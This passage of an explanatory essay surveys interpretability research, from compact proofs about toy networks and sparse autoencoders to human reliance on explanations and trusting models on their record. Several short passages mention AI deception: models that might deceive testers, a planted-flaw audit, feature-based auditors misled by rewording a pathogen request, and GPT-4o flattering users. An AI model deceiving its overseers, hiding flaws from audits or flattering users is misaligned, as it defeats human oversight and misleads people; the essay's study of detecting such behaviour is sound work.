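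| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the worst case | 2.1 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Group the small numbers and simplify attention as far as possible | 2.1 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

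The last column shows how much of the network a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. With no explanation, that is one score for each of the 64 possible answers to every sequence, or 64^5 ≈ 1.1 billion numbers.

The researchers wrote 102 versions of the program and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call this correlation suggestive, but some of it is probably built in, because they already had the explanation when they designed the short proofs. Better evidence comes from their failure to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, apparently because they did not understand how the network copies with so few weights. The quality of the explanation also mattered among proofs of the same length.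 They could guarantee higher accuracy for networks whose attention came closer to the simple pattern.

The networks were right 99.9% of the time even when a proof guaranteed only 32%. The gap comes mostly from what the researchers call structureless noise. Suppose a simplified description of a network makes 100 small errors, each of which raises or lowers a score by 1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 10. But a proof that doesn't establish their directions has to allow for a total of 100. When the researchers simplified three of the network's weight matrices separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

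### From toy tasks to harder ones

In the AXRP interview, Gross said that running every sequence of four numbers takes about a minute, and he compared the compute needed for 20 numbers to that of training GPT-4. With 64 possible values for each number, it would take far more than that. The 16 extra numbers multiply the number of sequences by 64^16, or about 8 × 10^28, so one minute would become about 10^23 years.

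Later work applied the method to two other small tasks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had published rival explanations of these networks. Wu and colleagues tried to turn both into proofs and got no useful guarantee from either. They then found structure that both teams had overlooked. A proof based on it ran three times as fast as checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. The speedup was small, but the proofs showed that the earlier explanations were incomplete.

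The networks that pick the largest number have only an attention layer, so they lack a language model's nonlinear processing layers, which Gross finds the hardest to compress. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained one such layer in networks that add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers knew what the layer computes, but only from running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

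∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each of the layer's neurons has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such estimates, so Yip and colleagues could bound the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs.

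These explanations are short and exact enough to use in proofs, but each one took a team of researchers to produce and covers only a simple calculation. Research on language models mostly uses automated methods that provide no guarantees.

### What a sparse autoencoder loses

Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so lists of active neurons are hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the model's activity at one layer into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately reconstructs the original activity from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

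In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that the company's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified that feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

To measure how much the features miss, researchers can replace a model's activity at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it and let the model continue from there. Bushnaq estimated that this usually reduces a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. His estimate relies on extrapolated curves that relate compute to performance, and others who shared his concern warned that the right curve is hard to find. But it fits the best result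 he knew of, in which GPT-4, with a 16-million-feature autoencoder at one layer, performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also reports this result.

Researchers often publish a more flattering figure called *loss recovered*. A model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the actual next word-piece, averaged over a text. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the autoencoder has 3, and the model with all activity at that layer set to zero has 13. Then:

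loss recovered = (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 91%

This sounds good only because it is compared with a wrecked model. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14% for the right word-piece, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. On the same scale, a model guessing at random among 50,000 word-pieces would have a loss of 10.8 and "recover" 20%. The scale also gives equal credit for equal reductions in loss, although a good model needs far more training than a poor one to reduce its loss by another half point.

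Features that reconstruct a model's activity poorly may still be useful. Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that features are informative, because the model's own neurons reconstruct its activity perfectly.

A related tool, the *crosscoder*, might remove the need to write a new proof by hand for each task. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that finds one set of features for several layers at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a procedure that could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. When researchers tried it on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, they got a meaningful guarantee for a single processing layer, but the errors were too large to get one for the whole model.

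One source of error is that the proof treats each neuron as responding to one feature, when several features act on it together. The strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average. Changing the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, so some of the overlap came from the crosscoder rather than the model.

### Dividing up the weights

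Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activity but not how its weights produce that activity. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing up the weights themselves, with a method called *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. It treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and looks for a set of components, each a list of the same length, that meet three conditions:

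- The components add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few components as possible.
- Each component is as simple as possible, which means that it involves few layers and few independent patterns within a layer.

Together, these conditions keep the description of what the network does with an input short, because it covers only a few simple components. Braun and colleagues give the example of a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. That fact may be a single component even if it involves many neurons in several layers. Removing that component should change only the model's output about the sky.

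To find the components, a training algorithm estimates how much each one contributes to an output, keeps only the top few, and runs the network with those alone. It then adjusts the components to bring the result closer to the network's real output. Braun and colleagues tested this method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

Description length is a reasonable target, but as AlphaZero's training recipe illustrated, a short description can take too much computation for a person to use. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) also proposes judging explanations by their length, and it acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power.

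The first version of the method required too much computation for language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) required less, and in 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues applied a third version to a language model with 67 million weights. They used very simple components, each of which *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes as reading one direction in a layer's input and writing another to its output. A table of weights with 768 rows and 3,072 columns contains about 2.4 million numbers, while one such component needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840.

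The new version also uses a stricter test. Two components might cancel each other out, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing either one changes it. An explanation that left out both would give the right output but misdescribe the mechanism. To guard against this, an opposing algorithm searches during training for the combination of supposedly unneeded components whose removal most damages the output, which has to withstand it. The model's output was still recognisable after the algorithm had taken 20 steps to improve its attack, but not after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not be desirable anyway.

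The decomposition produced about 10,000 components that the model uses, and the model needs 205 of them on average for each word-piece. A person could read 205 short labels in a few minutes, but the components they describe together contain between 300,000 and 800,000 numbers. A page of text would need tens of thousands of labels, many of them repeated.

A small change in loss can also be misleading. The original model's loss was 2.71. When the researchers removed random amounts of the unneeded components, the loss rose to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. When they kept only the components with an estimated importance above one half, it rose to 3.02, which the original had reached after 8% of its training. Yet this last version keeps 96% of the original model's improvement in loss over blind guessing among its 50,277 word-pieces.

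The method keeps between 8% and 27% of the training compute while replacing the weight matrices in all four of the model's layers, which hold about 28 million of its 67 million weights. The GPT-4 autoencoder kept 10% while replacing the activity at one layer. This looks like progress, though the models are too different for a direct comparison. The researchers' announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but they have not yet shown this. A model with 70 billion weights is about a thousand times larger than the one they used.

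### The dispute over the field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers in May 2025 that more than a decade of such research had produced almost nothing of lasting value, citing problems with several methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one data set and a different kind in another. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, but their explanation became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

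In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University answered sceptics in general, without naming these two. He argued that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists continue to study, because people built the networks and can inspect every part of them. He also listed practical successes. In 2013, for example, researchers used a new method of explaining image classifiers to design a better classifier.

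But Potts defines interpretability much more broadly than Hendrycks and Hiscott do. He counts almost any careful study of how networks learn and behave, while they object to attempts to trace a model's steps through its neurons and circuits. So most of the successes on his list don't address their objection. As an alternative, they recommend a method they work on themselves, which Potts would presumably count as interpretability. It involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthening or weakening them.

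On safety, the two sides nearly agree. Potts wrote that he still had no success story for interpretability in this area. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of its internals to find the cause. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term.

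Amodei bases his case on the limits of such testing. He argues that if a model might deceive people, its behaviour in a test is weak evidence, much as a person's denial is weak evidence that they are not a terrorist. He wants an equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arose in training.

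The more recent results weaken the claim that these methods can't capture any of a language model's computations, but they don't yet include the safety success that Potts was missing.

### Three goals for interpretability

Much of the dispute depends on what people want the research to achieve. Some want a full account of a model, others an answer to one question about it, and others only a warning when something is wrong.

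A full account would let people predict what a model does with any input, and ideally prove the prediction correct. The networks that pick the largest of four numbers come closest, but even there one part was hard to compress. Gross doesn't see a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and he has advised projects that retrain networks to suppress their noise. *Compact Proofs* suggests estimating how errors usually combine instead of allowing for the worst case. That would give much better figures but lose the guarantee about rare inputs, which is the main reason to want a proof.

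Answering one question about a model requires explaining much less of it. The attribution graph that showed Claude going from Dallas to Texas to Austin left out most of the model, but researchers could still test it by swapping Texas for California. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand the weights their small model uses to predict emotions, and the model changed as they expected. Such an answer can be right even if the method loses most of a model's performance overall, as long as it preserves the relevant part. Researchers can check this by changing the original model and seeing what happens.

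A warning signal has to go off when a model is about to do harm and stay quiet otherwise, but it doesn't have to explain anything. DeepMind's experience suggests that a simple classifier may do this better than a set of readable features. Readable features can also be fragile. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found in five families of language models that rewording a sentence can change which features are most active, though the models' predictions sometimes changed too. In their example, after one change of wording to a request about growing a pathogen, the main features concerned workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

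Amodei's scan belongs mostly to this third kind. Its developers would have to test it on models with known faults and count the faults it missed and the false alarms it raised. People would then trust the scan because of its record, whether or not anyone could explain why it worked.

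## How much explanation people can use

A person could quickly read labels for the 205 or so components that Bushnaq and colleagues' model needs for each word-piece, but using an explanation is harder than reading it. Researchers who study how people use explanations have mostly tested much shorter ones. Some test whether people can predict what a model will do, and some ask whether people feel they understand it. Others measure *appropriate reliance*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

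### Lines, terms and new concepts

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and gave them rules about aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand. One rule might be that an alien is sad on rainy weekends, and another that a sad alien wants either spices or both vegetables and candy. Participants saw the weather, the rules and a recommended meal, and judged whether the meal fitted the rules. In a parallel version, they judged drugs for an alien's symptoms. The researchers analysed answers only from the 452 people who did well enough on practice questions.

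Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people for a similar experiment and analysed data from 367 of them. They added two tasks, predicting a recommendation from the rules and working out whether changing one fact would change the verdict on a recommendation.

The table gives the average change in response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly. The first number in each cell is for recipes and the second for medicines.

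| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8, +3.3 | +1.0, +1.2 |
| One more term in each line's recommendation | +1.3, +1.7 | +1.6, +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4, +4.6 | +5.9, +6.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +2.4, +2.1 | +0.9, +1.9 |
| Concepts written out in place, not named | −15.3, −11.8 | −7.9, −13.0 |

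Most of the effects of terms and repetitions were too small to distinguish from chance. Lengthening an explanation from two lines to ten added almost half a minute to response times in the earlier experiment and eight or nine seconds in the later one. People also found longer explanations less satisfying. But Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of an explanation's form on accuracy, and Narayanan and colleagues found only slight effects.

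So people coped with ten lines by taking longer. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Lage and colleagues tried time limits in pilot studies, and accuracy fell sharply. They also excluded more than half of their recruits, nearly all for failing practice questions. Many of those people were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have been unable to use the rules, so the results probably understate how often people fail.

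New concepts slowed people down the most. For example, one set of rules defined "windy" as the alien coughing or checking the news. The researchers expected such names to help, but people were faster when the rules repeated the definition wherever it applied. This seems to count against the hope that researchers can shorten explanations by finding bigger steps. However, participants were seeing each concept for the first time, whereas engineers have had time to get used to a half-adder.

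The components of a trained network are more like the aliens' concepts than like half-adders, because they would be new to most readers. At six seconds each, working through 205 components would take about 20 minutes for a single word-piece. This estimate is very rough because the experiments tested no more than five concepts.

The hardest questions were about whether changing a fact would change the recommendation. In Lage and colleagues' experiments on length, these questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predicting a recommendation, and the odds of a right answer were only about a fifth to a quarter as high. A refused loan applicant is likely to ask this sort of question, and even a complete set of short rules doesn't make it easy to answer.

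### A model with three numbers

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better decisions with a model they can follow. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. The simplest model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

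Some participants saw this formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also tested a model that used eight facts about each flat instead of two, again showing it with or without its formula. All participants saw the same flats, and the two models' rounded predictions agreed on nearly all of them, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so the model was more simulatable, in Lipton's terms. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary flats, where the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' adjusted versions.

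The researchers also included flats that the model was bound to misprice. One was a real flat with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, which had sold for about $649,000. The short formula prices it at $1,190,000, and people with a model's help priced it less accurately than people who had no model. Another flat, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula prices it at about $1.5 million. Participants who saw a formula stayed closer to that inflated figure than those who saw only the prediction.

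The last result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high. It disappeared in a third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they heard about the model. It came back in the fourth, but the difference between the groups was no longer statistically detectable when people were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably distracted people from the flat itself. The fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, so three numbers were apparently enough to distract them.

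The warning only partly solves the problem, because someone must first know which cases are unusual. People also needed to know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom flat, but that fact isn't in the formula, and a shorter explanation of the model would not have supplied it.

Yet the formula was very useful to the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom flat after noticing how much a bathroom added to the model's price. Transparency helped people who were looking for the model's faults and had time to think about them, though it hindered people pricing one flat after another.

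### Feeling informed

Participants in the first experiment said they were slightly more confident in the short, visible model than in the hidden eight-fact one, although they didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment. People's reports about an explanation are often a poor guide to how well they can use it.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes one in which people rated their understanding lower whenever researchers asked them to apply it. They had apparently overestimated how much they understood. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in an AI system, but such ratings can't show whether people actually understood the system better.

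Whether people feel they have been told enough doesn't simply depend on length either. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people who received a model's full structure found it hard to understand and not detailed enough. They made the same complaints about counterfactual explanations, which are very short. They were happier with a picture of where the model's decisions changed and with scores for the importance of each input, although such scores may reveal little, as the lender's two rules showed.

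### Accepting wrong advice

Explanations don't always help people notice when a model is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Those who got an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong.

Newer experiments with language models give similar results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictional model. When an answer came with supporting details, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the details contradicted each other or if the answer came with links to sources. The explanations gave reasons why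 an answer was correct and did not describe how a model had produced it, but most chatbot users get this kind of explanation too.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured the trade-off more precisely. Each of their 240 participants received advice from GPT-5.1 and judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications, and some saw both. The last row of the table shows the score someone would have achieved by always taking the advice.

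| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All of these | 77% | 35% | 67% |
| (Always take the advice) | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Overall accuracy rose because people agreed more often with the AI, which was usually right. They did not get better at spotting its mistakes. Across all conditions, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of incorrect advice they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

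The separate verdicts had a clearer drawback. With them, people followed right advice 4.9 percentage points more often but rejected wrong advice 6.1 points less often. If the AI is right 75% of the time, this improves accuracy by 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 = 2.2 points. If it had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, accuracy would have fallen by 0.6 points. Most of the change came from cars for which the two verdicts agreed. People treated agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had made sure that advice was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed.

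These are small effects from one experiment, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the original size. But the general pattern fits an earlier meta-analysis, cited by Mishra and colleagues, in which AI advice improved people's performance and explanations did not improve it further.

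Expertise may help somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and people recruited online were wrong 76% of the time. When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

These findings show that people mostly don't use explanations to catch errors when an explanation argues for an answer and they have no easy way to check it. The findings don't rule out that people can do so under other conditions, and Kim's participants did better when the answer gave them something to check or contained a visible contradiction.

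### Machine readers

An AI system can read far more than a person. Short labels for all 10,000 or so components in Bushnaq's model would be about as long as a novel. Many language models can now read that much at once, and could then summarise the labels or answer questions about them. Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025) built *KnowThyself*, a chat assistant that works in a similar way. Users upload a language model and ask about it in ordinary language, and the assistant chooses suitable analysis tools and explains the results.

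But even a machine can't simply read a whole trace. If each of the 140 billion operations in the trace of a 70-billion-weight model took only one word-piece to write down, the trace would still be a tenth as long as the model's training data. Machine readers are more useful when they run experiments on a network than when they read its trace.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automated such experiments. Their system proposes several competing explanations of a feature inside a language model, tests them on specially written prompts, and revises them. They report that these explanations are sharper than those a language model gives when it labels a feature in a single attempt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) predicts that a sufficiently capable agent with many such tools would make it hard for a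 model to hide deception.

Language models also make mistakes when reading explanations. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) gave a language model the printed description of a simple statistical model and asked it numerical questions. In one example, the language model passed three tests but could not work out what change to an input would produce a given output, although the description contained everything it needed. Lage's participants also had the most trouble with questions about changes.

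It is hard to tell whether a machine reader has used an explanation. In a common test, the reader must predict another model's outputs from the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation. For instance, if the other model answers science questions well, a reader that knows the answers can predict its outputs without any explanation.

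Researchers can instead check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions about a network as human experts did. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that the agent may have memorised the published findings or guessed them, and that the experts' own explanations may be subjective or incomplete.

Someone who relies on a machine's summary therefore has to trust that the long explanation was faithful, that the machine used it and reported it accurately, and that the summary didn't omit a dangerous exception. They can't check any of this by reading the summary. The machine is usually a large language model too, so the person may now depend on two opaque systems instead of one. Because the summary will be fluent and full of supporting detail, people may well accept it whether or not it's right, as they did with Theta's answers.

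A person can still test the machine reader's claims. If it reports that a parole model ignores hair colour, they can change the hair colour in a few hundred files and see whether the scores move. They should choose the files themselves, or have someone independent do it, because the reader might pick cases that happen to support its claim. Testing takes much less work than reading the long explanation, but it only covers claims that someone thinks to test. For everything else in the summary, the person has to rely on how often the reader's earlier claims were right.

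## The case for trusting a system on its record

Someone who relies on a machine reader because its earlier claims turned out right is trusting it on its record. Reliabilism is the general view that a belief or output is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain that process. A bank that took this view would check how often its risk model had predicted repayment correctly, and would not need an explanation of the model's weights.

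### What people want explanations for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people mostly want it for other purposes. They may want to justify relying on an output, prevent discrimination, or decide what to do when an algorithm and a person disagree. Lipton had also found the motives for interpretability "diverse and occasionally discordant".

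Krishnan argues that people can often reach these ends in other ways. A bank can find out whether its model discriminates without working through the weights, by comparing refusal rates for groups that repay equally well and checking whether the training data under-represent one of them. She adds that if people treat interpretability as the only solution, they stop looking for others.

Krishnan's argument works best where the aim is a measurable result. Comparing refusal rates shows that a model treats two groups differently, but not why, and the bank may need some insight into the model to repair it. Even without that insight, the bank could retrain the model on better data and compare the rates again. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it may stop people from ensuring that a model works on new patients, or stop clinicians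 and machines from making good decisions together. The experiments on reliance described earlier also support Krishnan, since explanations seldom made people better at rejecting wrong advice.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can survey the steps of most computer simulations, but they argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results. They start from Alvin Goldman's version of reliabilism, which he illustrated with an espresso machine. A good cup today gives us reason to expect another tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

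On Goldman's view, a belief from a reliable process is justified even if nobody has shown that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this can't explain why scientists put so much effort into testing their methods. Their own version, *computational reliabilism*, lets a researcher believe a simulation's results without checking its steps, but anyone who calls the simulation reliable has to give reasons. They list four sources of such reasons:

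- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several models with different structures and see where they agree. Marco Ajelli's team simulated an epidemic in Italy with one model that represented individual people and another that represented populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5% to 10% more of the population infected.
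- *A history of successes and failures* with the techniques that went into the simulation.
- *Expert knowledge* of the assumptions and of the range in which results should fall. Durán and Formanek consider this weak by itself, though climate scientists have to rely on it heavily because data for validation are scarce.

The methods behind these reasons must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

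Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism for simulations, in which people choose the equations, and Durán later applied it to medical AI with Karin Jongsma. Some of its sources of evidence for reliability are weaker for trained models. Verification needs a specification, and nobody can write down the function that a pedestrian detector should compute. Robustness analysis needs models that can go wrong in different ways, but ten networks trained on the same skewed data may agree because they share the skew. Validation carries over best, so most of the evidence about a learned model has to come from comparing its outputs with the world.

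### Medicines without mechanisms

Medicine has long relied on this sort of evidence. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the 1970s. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that opaque models are not so different from the rest of medicine, and that careful testing matters more than explanation wherever knowledge of causes is patchy. He allows that structural engineers, who understand the relevant causes well, can and should explain their decisions.

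London also argues that medical explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these participants developed more lung cancer, and died more often, than those who took neither. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice".

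The comparison with drugs makes machine learning look more trustworthy than it is, for two reasons. First, a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas developers often test a diagnostic model only on stored records. London would remove this difference by requiring trials that compare a model with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. The second difference is harder to remove. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1899, but retraining changes a model, so the old trial may not apply to the new version.

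### Hinton and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, has defended trusting AI systems on their performance. In a *Wired* interview published in December 2018, he said it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted that AI systems explain themselves. He argued that people can't explain most of what they do, and that asking them to explain a hiring decision forces them to make up a story. He wanted regulators to run experiments to see whether a system was biased, or whether it would kill fewer people than a human would. In 2020 he described a choice between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but cannot explain how it works, and asked whether people wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

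Most people would probably choose the AI, but the example takes the 90% figure for granted, and establishing it is the hardest part. A real patient would need to know how anyone arrived at that figure and whether it held for cases like hers.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, took the same side in a debate at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2017. The organisers of the symposium that included the debate had argued, in NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that straightforward black-box models could not make self-driving cars safe, because people needed ways to understand the cars' rare but serious mistakes. LeCun replied that testing is what matters in the end, and he too cited aspirin. Rich Caruana, who had studied a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, answered that people can find some faults in the testing only if they can interpret the model.

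At the same conference, Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because its methods lacked a theory. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have nearly always come before the theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. That dispute was about training algorithms, not about why a trained model gives a particular output. The example is also not entirely reassuring, because steam boilers kept exploding for much of the nineteenth century while engineers learned to make them safe.

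LeCun still held this view in December 2023. Cassan, in *AI in Healthcare*, quotes him as saying that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is". LeCun added that people who take a taxi trust the driver's brain without being able to explain it.

### The charge of a double standard

The taxi driver illustrates a common complaint, that people demand explanations from machines when they could not explain themselves either. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton describes a writer who chooses the next word of a sentence with no idea why it came to mind, and who can only make up a partly true story afterwards.

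Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality. When the researchers asked whether position had made a difference, nearly all the shoppers said it hadn't.

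A more famous example concerns parole, the decision that Alexander imagined a machine making. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65% after a meal break. If hunger or tiredness caused the fall, the judges' official reasons left out something that decided many cases.

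But much of the fall may have had other causes. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal that the cases were not heard in random order. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, about 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2. He simulated judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break, and part of the drop appeared even though the simulation did not include hunger.

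The parole study is therefore weak evidence about hunger, though the complaint about double standards doesn't depend on it. The study is also a problem for people who would rely on records alone, because everyone in the dispute looked at the same boards' rulings and still could not agree on whether the cause was hunger, lawyers or scheduling.

Nobody demands a complete and faithful explanation from a surgeon, so it is unfair to demand one from a machine. But a machine needs a longer record than a person does. A driving examiner can judge a learner in less than an hour only because the examiner already knows a lot about people, for instance that someone who stops for one pedestrian will also stop for another who is dressed differently. Nobody could assume the equivalent about CLIP, which recognised apples until someone stuck a paper label on one. A thousand cars running the same model may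 also all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of the cases it meets, and testers draw n of those cases independently. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A model that failed more often would be even less likely to have a clean record. This is what testers mean when they say, after 3,000 trials with no failures, that the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For small rates, this upper limit at 95% confidence is close to 3/n.

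| Independent trials, none failed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Whether a 0.1% limit on the failure rate is good enough depends on the use. A system that handles ten million requests a day could fail 10,000 times a day and still be within that limit. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If a person needs a minute to check each output, that is 50,000 hours of work, or 25 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

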